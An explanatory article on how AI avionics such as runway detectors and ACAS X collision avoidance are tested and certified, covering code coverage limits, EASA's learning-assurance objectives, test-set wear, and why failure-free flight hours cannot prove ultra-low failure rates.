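# Testing AI Avionics in Simulation and in Flight

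## What is cockpit AI, and why do the usual software tests fall short?

Cockpit AI is software that helps fly an aircraft or advises its crew, and whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Most of it consists of neural networks. A neural network is a long series of multiplications and additions, and a training program adjusts its constants, called weights, until the outputs fit a large collection of examples. In the usual method of testing avionics software, which is older than cockpit AI, engineers write down what the software must do, test each requirement, and then check that the tests ran all of the code. This method has served aviation well, but it assumes that a program's behaviour comes from rules its programmers wrote, which isn't true of a neural network.

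### The main kinds

A runway detector uses a neural network to locate the runway in images from a forward-facing camera. Geometry is then used to calculate the aircraft's position relative to the touchdown point. EASA, the European aviation regulator, examined a visual landing guidance system with the company Daedalean as a use case for its concept paper on machine learning (Issue 02, 2024).

Speech systems turn a controller's radio call into text, and then into data the avionics can use. If the controller clears an aircraft to descend to 12,000 feet, the system might offer that altitude for the pilot to accept. If the system gets a digit wrong and the pilot accepts it, two aircraft could end up at the same altitude.

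Crew advisers make a suggestion and leave the decision to the pilot. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe one from Collins Aerospace, called Recommended Cruise Level, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. It is a compact neural network that suggests a cruising altitude and replaces an algorithm that needed much more computation.

In learned flight control, a neural network's outputs move the aircraft. A well-known testbed is VISTA, an F-16 that the US Air Force modified to run experimental controllers. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) covers control barrier functions on VISTA. These are mathematical limits that keep commands from taking the aircraft out of a safe region.

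Conventional automation can do as much as any of these, or more. An autopilot compares the measured heading with the selected one and moves the controls by a formula that an engineer chose. An automatic landing system follows radio beams from the runway and raises the nose at a height specified in a written requirement. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-35 takes the controls and steers away from the terrain if the pilot does not respond to its warning. A cruise-altitude adviser has far less authority, but it is harder to certify by the old methods because nobody wrote its rules.

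Developers normally freeze a network before it flies. The US regulator, the FAA, calls these frozen networks "learned" AI in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), and leaves "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service, to research.

### Collision avoidance and ACAS X

Collision avoidance, the remaining kind, is the test problem in much of the research on checking neural networks. Airliners today carry TCAS II, which interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and gives two sorts of warning. A traffic advisory points out the other aircraft. A resolution advisory is an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain that TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines and applies a large set of if-then rules to the result. Changing one rule can affect the collision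 risk and the number of nuisance alerts in ways that are hard to predict.

ACAS X, the successor, has a table of numbers where TCAS has rules. Designers compute the table before flight:

1. They describe an encounter by a few quantities. For vertical manoeuvres these are the difference in altitude, the two vertical speeds, the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation, and the previous advisory.
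2. They divide those quantities into a grid and set penalties. A collision costs a great deal. Issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory costs a little.
3. A program starts from the moment of collision and works backwards in time. For every grid state and every possible advisory it calculates the expected total penalty, averaged over random accelerations of the other aircraft and delays in the pilot's response.

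In flight the exact state is uncertain, so the software takes a weighted average of the table's values over several possible states and chooses the advisory with the lowest expected cost.

The family has a version for each type of user: Xa for large airliners, Xo for special operations such as closely spaced parallel approaches, Xu for unmanned aircraft, sXu for small unmanned aircraft, and Xr for helicopters. The FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024) lists Xa, with Xo as an option, among the systems that aircraft may use in US airspace. FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance* reports that European regulators have also acted to permit ACAS X. It also describes a simulation of the January 2025 collision between a regional jet and a military helicopter over the Potomac. The simulation found that a prototype of Xr would have given the helicopter's crew a traffic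 advisory 73 seconds before the collision. Neither TCAS nor Xa would have issued a resolution advisory, because both suppress those advisories at low altitude.

Whether ACAS X counts as AI depends partly on how AI is defined. The FAA describes it as a product of machine learning, but its table comes from optimisation over a model of encounters, and an engineer can look up any entry. The neural-network versions are more clearly AI, and they were developed because the table is so big. For ACAS Xu's horizontal manoeuvres, the full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Designers shrank it by a factor of 180, but it was still over 2 GB, and a sensible limit for older certified avionics was about 120 MB.

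Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a network that approximated the table in 2.4 MB. To make it run fast enough, they split it into 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. Over 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks had slightly fewer near mid-air collisions than the table (1.451 per 10,000 encounters against 1.472) but reversed their advisories somewhat more often.

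*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the 45 networks widely used in research with the lookup table, state by state. The networks matched the table 92 to 99% of the time in states where it calls for no action, but only 57 to 70% of the time in states where it calls for a turn.

Both findings can be true. The networks can disagree with the table without being wrong, and in one of Julian and colleagues' encounters they alerted seven seconds earlier than the table and so avoided a near collision. Still, no-action states fill most of the table, so a tester who looked only at the overall average would miss the weak agreement in the states where a manoeuvre matters.

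The neural versions are still at the research stage. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) uses HCAS and VCAS, open-source systems that imitate early ACAS X prototypes. The full systems have state spaces up to 10,000 times larger, so good results on the imitations do not necessarily carry over.

### Failure categories and assurance levels

How much evidence a system needs depends on what happens when it fails. For large aeroplanes, the guidance for the US and European rule on equipment safety (25.1309 in both codes) defines five failure categories and limits how often a failure in each may occur. The category determines the design assurance level, and DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, sets the evidence required at each level.

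| Failure category | Typical effect | Ceiling per flight hour | Level | Code coverage under DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) | A | Statement, decision and MC/DC |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people on board | 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) | B | Statement and decision |
| Major | Much heavier crew workload, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) | C | Statement |
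| Minor | Slightly heavier workload | 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) | D | None |
| No safety effect | None | No ceiling | E | None |

For a sense of scale, Katz and colleagues put mid-air collisions of jet transports at about one in 650 million flight hours.

Engineers can check a pump or a circuit against the ceiling by calculating how often it will fail, because parts wear out at known rates. Software does not wear out. Its faults are present from the start and appear whenever a particular input triggers them, so engineers do not normally calculate a failure rate for a conventional program. They rely instead on the level, which requires stricter design and testing as the consequences of failure get worse. Developers can measure a neural network's error rate, but measuring one as low as a billionth per hour would take an impractical amount of flying.

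Collins and the FAA put the cruise-altitude adviser at level D because the pilot makes the decision. A runway detector that steered a landing with no independent check would belong at level A. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will not at first accept learned components at level A or B.

### What code coverage measures

Under DO-178C, testers derive tests from requirements. Suppose a requirement reads "the system shall alert when another aircraft is closer than 3 km, and not otherwise". The tester writes cases at 2.9 km and 3.1 km, and others where the distance is missing or impossible.

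Structural coverage is a check on those tests. Statement coverage means every statement has run at least once. Decision coverage means every decision has come out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, also requires that each condition inside a decision has changed the outcome on its own. NASA's *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* shows certifiers how to check an MC/DC claim by hand.

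Take a warning that sounds if the landing gear is up and either the aircraft is low or the flaps are set for landing. The three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

- gear up, low, flaps not set: warning
- gear down, low, flaps not set: no warning
- gear up, not low, flaps not set: no warning
- gear up, not low, flaps set: warning

Each condition changes the result once while the other two stay fixed. If some code has still not run after all the requirements-based tests, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. This works because different behaviours in handwritten software are mostly in different branches.

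Now replace the 3 km rule with a network of two neurons. The input x is the distance to the other aircraft in kilometres, and the system alerts if the output y is above zero:

h₁ = max(0, x − 2)
h₂ = max(0, x − 6)
y = 1 − h₁ + 2h₂

In a test at 4 km, the first neuron gives 2, the second gives 0, and y is −1, so the system correctly gives no alert. This one test runs every line of the network's code. A programmer would normally write the "max" step once and use it for both neurons, so the test also covers both of that step's outcomes, positive for the first neuron and zero for the second. The network itself now has 100% statement coverage, decision coverage and MC/DC. The comparison of y with zero comes after the network, and a second test at 1 km, where y is 1 and the system correctly alerts, completes the coverage of that step.

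At 10 km the neurons give 8 and 4, and y is 1, so the system alerts for an aircraft that is far away. It does the same at every distance beyond 9 km. Changing the weight of 2 to 1 removes the fault, but the code, both test results and the coverage report stay the same. The coverage report could not reveal the fault because it measures only which code the tests run, and the fault was in a weight.

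Bezzecchi and colleagues likewise note that a single test case can give full structural coverage of a real network. In an early experiment, *DeepXplore* (2017) ran ten random inputs through networks for tasks such as recognising images and detecting malicious files. The inputs covered 100% of the code every time, but never activated more than 34% of the neurons. *DeepXplore* therefore proposed counting active neurons instead, but the two-neuron network shows why that may not be enough either. A test at 7 km activates both neurons and gives the correct negative output, yet the false alert remains. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) cites studies that found no significant correlation between this kind of coverage and the number of misclassified inputs in natural test sets.

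A tester would catch the false alert by trying every distance from 0 to 20 km. A computer can also try all of the roughly 120 million grid points in the horizontal ACAS Xu table and check each result against a stored correct answer. A runway detector can't be tested this way, because a greyscale image of one million pixels, each with 256 shades, can take 256 to the power of a million forms, and no requirement describes a runway pixel by pixel. The FAA says the usual approach fails here because a designer can derive requirements for the system as a whole but cannot trace them down to thousands of individual weights.

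### Describing what a runway detector will meet

Since running all the code proves so little, testers have to sample the conditions of use, so they need a description of those conditions. The operational design domain, or ODD, states the ranges and combinations of conditions in which the AI component should work. For a simple runway detector, it might cover daytime approaches to paved runways, from 5 km out to 500 m, with the sun at least 3 degrees above the horizon, visibility of at least 5 km, and a dry or wet surface. Under the definition in EASA's glossary, the ODD also includes how often each value should occur and how the ranges depend on one another. For example, this detector might need 8 km of visibility at the far end of the approach but only 5 km close in. The ODD is separate from the flight envelope, which is the range of speeds, altitudes, loads and attitudes within which the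 aircraft may fly. A gentle approach at midnight is well inside the aircraft's flight envelope but outside this ODD.

Developers divide their images into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the network's weights and the validation set to choose between versions, such as networks with more or fewer layers. They hold back the test set until the end and use it only to measure the finished model. (Elsewhere in aviation, "validation" usually means checking that the requirements are right, which causes some confusion.) Keeping the sets separate takes care because two video frames from the same approach are nearly identical. If one goes into training and the other into testing, the score will overstate how well the network handles new images.

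An edge case is a situation inside the ODD in which one parameter has a rare value, such as a sun only 4 degrees above the horizon. In a corner case, two or more parameters have rare values at the same time, such as that low sun and a runway covered in water. Under EASA's wording, each value must be rare on its own, so two common values that almost never occur together would not count, though that combination might be just as rare in the data.

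If one approach in 100 has the very low sun, one in 100 has the flooded runway, and the two are independent, then one in 10,000 has both. A test set of 20,000 approaches that follows real frequencies, and so is representative, would contain about two of them. Completeness, the degree to which the test data cover every required part of the ODD, would require many more. Testers therefore have to add rare cases on purpose, which makes the set less representative.

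An out-of-distribution input is unlike the data that developers used to build the model, but it can still be inside the ODD. If every training image shows dark asphalt, for example, a pale concrete runway is out of distribution even though the ODD above allows it. The midnight approach lies outside the ODD, and EASA calls such an input an outlier. De-icing fluid on the lens breaks none of the listed limits, because nobody thought to list the state of the lens. EASA calls an input that a better ODD would have excluded a novelty, and a check against the listed parameters cannot catch it.

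Once the test results are good enough, developers freeze the trained model and convert it into an inference model that runs on the aircraft's computer. Conversion can round the weights and shift the outputs slightly, so the inference model needs its own tests. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the real avionics computer runs while a simulator supplies the camera images. The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between a system's behaviour in the simulator and in the real aircraft, and badly simulated glare or vibration contributes to it. In flight, a separate function called a run-time monitor can check the network's output and reject it or hand over to a backup. Learning assurance is EASA's term for the planned activities that give confidence in the trained model and its data.

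## What tests must a cockpit AI pass, and in what order?

As of late 2026, no rule in force in Europe or the United States lists specific tests for cockpit AI. Developers must meet the ordinary equipment safety rules and agree with the regulator, project by project, on what evidence will show that they do. However, EASA's concept paper sets out a detailed sequence of tests.

Engineers usually draw the development of a system as a V, with requirements running down the left side and tests running back up the right. A neural network needs two Vs, which form a W, because developers in effect build it twice. They train and test it on ordinary computers, then convert it for the aircraft and test it again there. EASA numbers its objectives for the trained network LM-01 to LM-16 and those for the converted one IMP-01 to IMP-12. The numbers give a sensible order, but developers normally repeat the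 steps many times.

### The network and its test images

The runway detector in EASA's worked example is Daedalean's Visual Landing System, the subject of a year-long research project that Yakushev reported to the FAA. The network receives colour images of 512 by 512 pixels and marks the four corners of the runway. Conventional software uses the corners to calculate how far the aircraft is from the planned descent path and shows the pilot the result on a display. The system is for light aircraft making daytime approaches to hard-surface runways in weather good enough to fly by sight.

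None of the tests mean much if the images have the wrong answers attached. Annotators mark the four corners in every image, and reviewers check the work using ISO 2859-1, a standard for sampling inspection. Daedalean also made sure that the test set did not consist only of runways the network had trained on, since even a new approach to a familiar runway can flatter the score. A separate group put the test set together and nobody labelled it until the test phase, so the developers could not have tuned the network to it. (For less critical systems, EASA may accept some overlap between training and test data.)

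### Tests of the trained network

Under LM-09, the developer scores the network on the test set, measuring whether it detects a runway and how accurately it locates the runway.

EASA's example uses precision and recall to measure how well the network detects a runway. Suppose 1,000 test images contain a runway and 1,000 do not, and the network correctly detects a runway in 980 images and wrongly detects one in 10. Its recall, the share of real runways it found, is 98%. Its precision, the share of its detections that were right, is 980 out of 990, or about 99%.

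To score how accurately the network places a box, the example uses the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap to the total area they cover. If the true box is 100 pixels wide and the network draws one of the same size 10 pixels too far left, the distance is 1 − 90/110, or 0.18. The same 10-pixel error on a distant runway only 20 pixels wide gives 1 − 10/30, or 0.67. The average score therefore depends heavily on how many distant runways are in the test set.

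The developer passes these results to the engineers doing the safety assessment, who need them to estimate how often the system would mislead a pilot. EASA sets no pass mark, so the developer proposes acceptable levels, which depend on what the system is for, and the regulator judges whether they are strict enough.

A good score on one set of images could still be luck, so EASA also asks for a generalisation bound (LM-04). This is a limit on how much worse the network could do in service than it did in development. One classical bound is:

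gap < √[ (d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N ]

N is the number of training images, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. The VC dimension, d, measures how complicated a pattern that type of model can fit. For example, if d is one million, which is small for an image network, and δ is 5%, the bound with 10 million training images is 0.55. The error rate in service could therefore be 55 percentage points higher than in training. With a billion images, the bound would still be 9 points.

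EASA accepts that such bounds are often too loose to be useful for neural networks, and points to bounds calculated from the test set instead. With 10,000 test images, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured rate, whatever the size of the network. But the images must be independent samples of the conditions in service, so successive video frames don't qualify, and the developers must not have used the images to choose or correct the network. Under LM-14, the developer then checks the promised bound against the test results.

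LM-10 covers tests derived from requirements, much like those for conventional software. Daedalean's requirements set conditions on the size of the errors over sequences of frames. An invented example is "in 99% of approaches, the sideways error stays below 5 metres throughout the last kilometre". Sequences matter because the software that runs after the network smooths the network's output over time. It can compensate for one bad frame, but probably not for ten in a row with errors in the same direction. The developer also has to show that each requirement has at least one test.

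LM-11 and LM-12 come next, and both concern stability. LM-11 covers the training process. If swapping a few training images or starting from different random weights produces a very different network, the good result may have been a fluke. LM-12 covers how the finished network responds to small disturbances in its input, such as sensor noise. A tester might add a realistic amount of noise to an image and measure how far the predicted corners move. The disturbances should be typical of the operational design domain, and the tests have to cover the whole domain, including its edge and corner cases.

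The LM-13 tests come next and use harsher conditions. Some use bad weather that the design domain allows, such as fog or snow. Others use out-of-distribution inputs, where the right response may be to give no guidance. Daedalean's system switches off its output when it detects such an image or estimates that its uncertainty is high.

The last group under LM-13 is adversarial cases, which do not come from any requirement. A person or program searches for inputs that make the network fail. One method represents the network as linear equations with an on/off choice for each neuron. A solver then searches for a small change to a given input that pushes the output past a limit. If the solver proves that no such change exists, the output is guaranteed to stay within the limit for inputs close to the original.

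The two-neuron collision alert from the previous section shows how narrow such a guarantee is. At 8.9 km its output is −0.1, so it correctly gives no alert. If the solver can vary the distance by up to 0.2 km either way, it will find 9.1 km, where the output is +0.1 and the system gives a false alert. The same search around 4 km finds no error and would prove the network safe from 3.8 to 4.2 km. That proof is correct, but it doesn't cover the fault at 9 km. EASA calls formal methods promising for this objective but says they are so far limited to local checks of this kind.

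For LM-12 and LM-13, EASA's worked example is less thorough than the objectives. It points to two analyses by Daedalean. One used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output and could reveal that a network relies on a building beside the runway. The other calculated how errors in the corners affect the aircraft's estimated position. Both are useful, but neither tests the whole design domain in noise, fog and snow.

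Finally, the developer records a full description of the model (LM-15) and confirms that the tests are complete (LM-16), including that they cover every pair of operating parameters.

### Conversion and retesting on the aircraft's computer

After training, engineers convert the network for use on the aircraft. They remove the parts used only for training, turn the weights into constants and change the file format. They may also switch to simpler arithmetic so that the network runs faster. Under IMP-01, they state in advance how far the converted network's outputs may differ from those of the trained one.

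Even a small tolerance matters. If a 512-pixel image covered a 60-degree field of view, one pixel would span about 0.12 degrees, or roughly 6 metres at a distance of 3 km. If an optimisation changes the network's behaviour, as removing some of its connections might, EASA treats it as part of training rather than routine conversion, so that the tests of the trained network cover it.

After conversion, the sequence continues:

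- **IMP-05:** Engineers build the converted network into software or hardware under the existing aviation standards. EASA says graphics processors will need guidance of their own, partly because their timing can be hard to predict.
- **IMP-06:** They list the properties that conversion should preserve and check that it has. EASA expects this to need special methods such as formal proof.
- **IMP-07:** They compare the training computer with the aircraft's computer. Different mathematical libraries may round or add numbers differently, for instance. Developers can skip this step if they check all the network's properties directly on the aircraft's computer.
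- **IMP-08 to IMP-10:** They repeat the performance, stability and robustness tests on the converted network, and explain any difference from the earlier results.
- **IMP-11:** They test the network against its requirements once it is part of a larger component.
- **IMP-12:** They confirm that all of this is complete.

EASA suggests repeating the robustness tests with edge cases, corner cases and out-of-distribution inputs, but does not mention adversarial inputs. That seems to be a gap, because when an input only just produces the right answer, a small rounding difference could produce a wrong one.

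For IMP-11, EASA asks for at least two test environments. In the first, the component runs on its target platform, the computer it will use in flight. Testers can feed it stored images, compare its outputs with the known answers, and check whether it has enough memory and finishes in time. Timing matters because a light aircraft approaching at 70 knots covers about 36 metres a second, so a position that arrives 0.2 seconds late is about 7 metres out of date.

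In the second environment, the component sits inside its subsystem, with realistic connections to the rest of the aircraft and to the sensors that feed it directly. For the runway detector, the subsystem includes the camera, the software that prepares the images, the network, the software that tracks the runway from frame to frame, and the link to the display. Some faults only appear here, such as when the camera sends its colours in the order blue, green, red but the network requires red, green, blue. The network would pass every test in the first environment, where the stored images are already in the right order, but would receive images with red and blue swapped from the real camera. Tests in the first environment could also miss a different lens or a wrong time stamp.

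Once both are done, engineers test the complete system by conventional methods.

Daedalean's project did not reach this stage. Its flight tests ran on uncertified commercial hardware, including graphics processors, because time was short. For the tests on the converted network, EASA describes what a real project would do. The example therefore shows that many of the earlier steps are practical, but it gives developers much less guidance on the IMP objectives.

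### Why a test set wears out

Suppose the team finds from the test set that the detector misses wet runways in low sun. The team would naturally collect more images like that, retrain and test again. If the score on the same test set improves, it's hard to know how much of the improvement is real, because the team chose its correction by looking at those images. EASA warns that going back to correct the data or the training may invalidate the test set, and that the developer may then need a new, independent one.

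The effect can be large even if nobody cheats. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a network on the same 1,000 images, and each version has a true error rate of 5%. If the versions' mistakes are unrelated, the best one will typically have a measured error rate of about 3.7% by luck alone. Reporting that figure would understate the true error rate by about a quarter. On new images, the same version would be wrong about 5% of the time.

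Adversarial cases raise a similar problem. EASA suggests adding the failures that a search finds to the training data, so that the retrained network can handle them. This is sensible, but those failures can't then count as test cases, and the tester has to search the retrained network from scratch.

A new test set for a runway detector may require more flights, more runways and more hand labelling. A prudent developer would collect several sets at the start and keep the spares sealed.

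### What an update sets off

EASA distinguishes four kinds of change to an approved network and lists which objectives apply again after each. In simplified form:

| Change | Example | New data work | Retest the trained network | Retest on the aircraft's computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of use | Approval for another airport | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Task | An aircraft detector must now also find drones | Yes | Yes | Yes |
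| Training software | A newer version of the training framework | Final check only | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft's computer | A new processor | Final check only | Completeness check only | Yes |

The right-hand column is the same in every row. The developer must repeat the tests on the aircraft's computer if the processor changes, even if the weights stay the same, but can reuse most of the evidence about training.

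The table has no row for the most obvious update, retraining the network for the same task with more data from service. The closest match is a new place of use, where almost every test applies again. Repeating the tests makes sense after retraining because it can change any of the weights, and a network that has learned to handle snow may have become slightly worse at something it used to do well. The new tests alone would not reveal this, so the developer would also need to repeat the old ones.

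The FAA takes the same view of frozen networks. A developer may record data in service, train on it and release a new version, but has to assure the safety of each one. The FAA recognises that this limits how often developers can update, and wants future methods to include checks in proportion to the change. Until such methods exist, a developer who finds a modest weakness in service may put off correcting it because of the cost of approval.

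### What binds and what is still a proposal

Most of the binding rules predate AI. In the United States, the designer must show that a system performs its intended function and that its failures are rare or mild enough. The FAA expects these rules to be adequate for frozen networks, because they specify the result but not the method. It finds the detailed guidance on software and complex hardware inadequate, for the reasons given in the previous section. An aircraft that already has a standard airworthiness certificate must go through certification again before it can carry AI.

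EASA's concept paper is guidance, and EASA describes it as neither definitive nor detailed at this stage, but its objectives can become compulsory for a particular developer. EASA explains in its AI roadmap that it already applies the first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements the regulator writes for one project when the normal rules do not cover a new technology.

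Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 is the first step towards permanent European rules. EASA wrote it in response to the EU's AI Act, and it translates the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into specifications for aviation. It covers systems that assist people or work together with them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had published the proposal the previous November and closed comments in March, but had not yet replied to them. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to individual parts of aviation. Until then, makers of cockpit equipment will know the broad direction of the rules but not the exact requirements they must meet.

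Issue 03 of the concept paper is also a proposal. EASA (2026) released it in June and took comments until 12 August, and its consultation page still calls the document "Proposed Issue 3". It adds three subjects that Issue 02 leaves out:

- *Reinforcement learning*, in which a network learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, from rewards for good results. There is no stack of images with the right answers attached, so a developer can't simply carry over the LM-09 score.
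- *Symbolic AI*, which draws conclusions from an explicit store of facts and logical rules.
- *Advanced automation*, in which the human user may be somewhere else or not involved during the operation.

mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the opening chapters, describes another new idea called net safety benefit. If an AI system demonstrably makes flying safer overall, EASA could lower its required assurance level by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures. There is some logic to this, since the usual analysis counts the accidents a system might cause and gives no credit for those it would prevent. The difficulty is the evidence. A developer would have to measure the benefit convincingly before the system had seen much service, and would be asking for lighter scrutiny on the strength of it.

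Two industry bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are writing a standard known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the draft in August and September 2025. According to slides from SAE International & EUROCAE (2025), the standard covers networks that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service, up to design assurance level C. It does not cover information security or human factors. EUROCAE's target date for a companion report on reinforcement learning is June 2027. Regulators often accept industry standards as a way of meeting the rules, though the standards themselves aren't law. Such acceptance would give developers a much firmer basis for their work than separate negotiations.

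EASA reckons that Daedalean's runway detector could contribute to failures up to the hazardous category, even though it only displays guidance. On a large aeroplane that category normally means level B, which is above the draft standard's ceiling of level C. Connecting the detector to the autopilot could lead to worse failures. The standard would not cover the network unless an independent backup allowed engineers to give it a lower level.

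The American approach is more openly case by case. The FAA doubts that a single guideline prescribing one type of evidence would suit every use of AI. It works with each company through issue papers, which record a certification question and how the FAA and the company plan to resolve it. It prefers to start with minor functions, experimental aircraft and small drones, and to move towards critical functions as experience grows. It suggests extensive stress testing of the AI component, followed by tests of how the system and the aircraft behave when that component fails.

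This approach is flexible, but developers cannot know at the outset what evidence will be enough, and the FAA admits that this uncertainty is a barrier to getting products to market. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a research report the FAA published in June 2026, reviews existing ways of checking networks before flight and supervising them during it. It recommends new standards and certification processes written specifically for AI. The research ended in September 2024, before EASA's first proposed rules, so the report does not assess them, but it suggests that the existing methods the roadmap prefers will not be enough on their own.

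### Arguing for safety instead of following a list

There is another way to organise the evidence. The developer can state what has to be true of a safe system, then argue for it openly, step by step. The best-known version in aviation uses three statements called the Overarching Properties:

- **Intent:** what the developers have defined the system to do is what it actually needs to do.
- **Correctness:** under foreseeable operating conditions, the finished system does what they defined.
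- **Innocuity:** anything in the system beyond what the definition requires has no unacceptable effect on safety.

In July 2026 the FAA published *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, which applies this method to a level A AI system that autonomously lines an aircraft up with the runway. The system is imagined or at the prototype stage, and its function is of a kind that the lists avoid. The study looks for failures inherent to machine learning and writes requirements to contain a component whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. It then builds arguments from premises, each of which needs evidence. It also discusses hybrid certification, in which the developer can use existing standards for the conventional parts and the new method for the parts those standards don't fit.

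A simple argument for the correctness of a runway aligner might go like this:

1. On the test images, the network's sideways error was small enough in all but a known fraction of cases.
2. The test images are typical of the approaches the aircraft will fly.
3. The converted network gives the same answers as the tested one, within a stated tolerance.
4. When the error is too large, another part of the system notices and the aircraft goes around.
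5. Therefore the aircraft stays lined up with the runway, or abandons the landing, often enough for level A.

Changing the route does not save the developer much testing, because most of the evidence would come from the same tests that EASA lists. The first premise needs something like LM-09, and the third needs IMP-06 and IMP-08.

A list of objectives and an argument organize the evidence differently. With a list, a reviewer can check whether anything is missing and hold two companies to the same items, but a developer might complete every item without anyone asking whether the results show that the system is safe. The argument makes the weak points easier to see. The second premise is hard to establish for rare weather, and the fourth depends on the backup noticing the network's errors. If either premise is false, the conclusion doesn't follow, even if the test score is high.

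A well-written argument can persuade people without being sound. A premise such as "the test images are typical" is easy to state and accept, particularly for a reviewer who wants the project to succeed. European and American regulators might also disagree about the same argument, which would be a problem for a manufacturer selling in both markets.

Innocuity looks like the hardest of the three to show for a neural network. An engineer can delete conventional code that no requirement calls for, or show that it is harmless, but a network has no separate piece of code for each behavior. The false alert beyond 9 km came from the same weights that gave the right answers at 1 and 4 km. To show innocuity, engineers would probably have to limit what the network's outputs can do to the aircraft.

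The two routes also overlap, because EASA's objectives leave the thresholds open and a developer following the list still has to argue that the chosen ones are good enough. A developer could reasonably use both, with the list as a check that no test has been forgotten and an explicit argument to decide whether the results are sufficient. Neither route is ready for level A, though. The runway study covers only networks trained on labelled examples, and it concludes that the method needs further work before it is robust and practical across different levels of risk and autonomy.

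## How many failure-free hours would prove it safe?

A long enough run without failures can show that failures are probably rarer than some limit, but no number of hours can prove that a system will never fail. The limit for catastrophic failures is one per billion hours, and showing that a system meets it takes about three billion failure-free hours. A single aircraft flying day and night would need some 340,000 years.

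### Where the three billion comes from

If a cockpit AI fails at a constant average rate of r per flight hour, the chance of flying T hours without a failure is exp(−rT). A frozen network always gives the same output for the same input, so the randomness comes from the weather, traffic and runways the aircraft happens to meet.

The tester sets r to the highest acceptable rate. A system that fails at exactly that rate might still get through the test by luck, and the tester wants this to happen at most 5% of the time:

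exp(−rT) = 0.05
T = ln(20) / r ≈ 3 / r

A system with a higher failure rate would complete T hours without a failure even less often, so if the system under test does so, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that its true failure rate is below r.

| Target per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One aircraft flying continuously | 100 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 1 year |
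| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 100 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 10,000 years |

The 95% confidence level means that a system whose failure rate is at or above the limit would pass the test no more than one time in 20. The probability that this particular system is good enough is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the tester knew beforehand.

Even a system that fails at a tenth of the permitted rate has a 26% chance of at least one failure during the run. After one failure, the tester needs about 4.7/r hours in total instead of 3/r.

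### Hours, landings and encounters

The regulatory ceilings are per flight hour, but a runway detector matters only during an approach. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, suggest stating requirements for flight-control software per flight, because dangerous failures are most likely at take-off and landing.

If flights last two hours on average, a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour allows 2 × 10⁻⁹ per landing, and the test needs 1.5 billion failure-free landings. In normal service, those landings would take the same three billion hours. An aircraft flying only circuits, at six landings an hour, would still need 250 million hours.

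Collision avoidance looks more promising. Suppose an aircraft has a dangerous encounter once every 1,000 hours. The system could then fail in one in a million encounters and still meet the limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, so three million failure-free encounters would be enough. A simulator can skip the uneventful hours, and Julian and colleagues ran 10 million encounters for their compressed network. However, the result would hold only for encounters like the simulated ones.

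In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long testing would take for systems that receive inputs at different rates. They assumed a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission and a tenth of a second per test. A system that receives one input a month would need about 16 days of testing. One that receives an input every minute would need 1,900 years, and a flight-control system with ten inputs a second would need 1.14 million years. They add that systems that receive inputs less often usually take longer to run each test, and that somebody has to work out whether each answer was right.

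### Why fixing faults does not close the gap

Both papers, published in 1993, consider the objection that developers find and remove faults, so perhaps they could measure how fast the software is improving and extrapolate.

Butler and Finelli of NASA tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as testers removed six bugs. A straight line through the logarithms of those figures predicts that the program will reach the target once testers have removed 23 bugs. But the 23rd bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, finding the last necessary bug would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even on the generous assumption that the trend continues that far.

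Littlewood and Strigini explain that testing and fixing software brings diminishing returns because testing tends to find frequent faults first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the software less. In test data from a command and control system, after 40 failures the total test time was 22 times the average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

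They then conclude that, for someone with no other information, there is a 50% chance that a system that has run for t hours without a failure will run for another t hours without one. A thousand failure-free hours therefore imply a 50% chance of a failure-free next thousand, but provide very little evidence about the next million.

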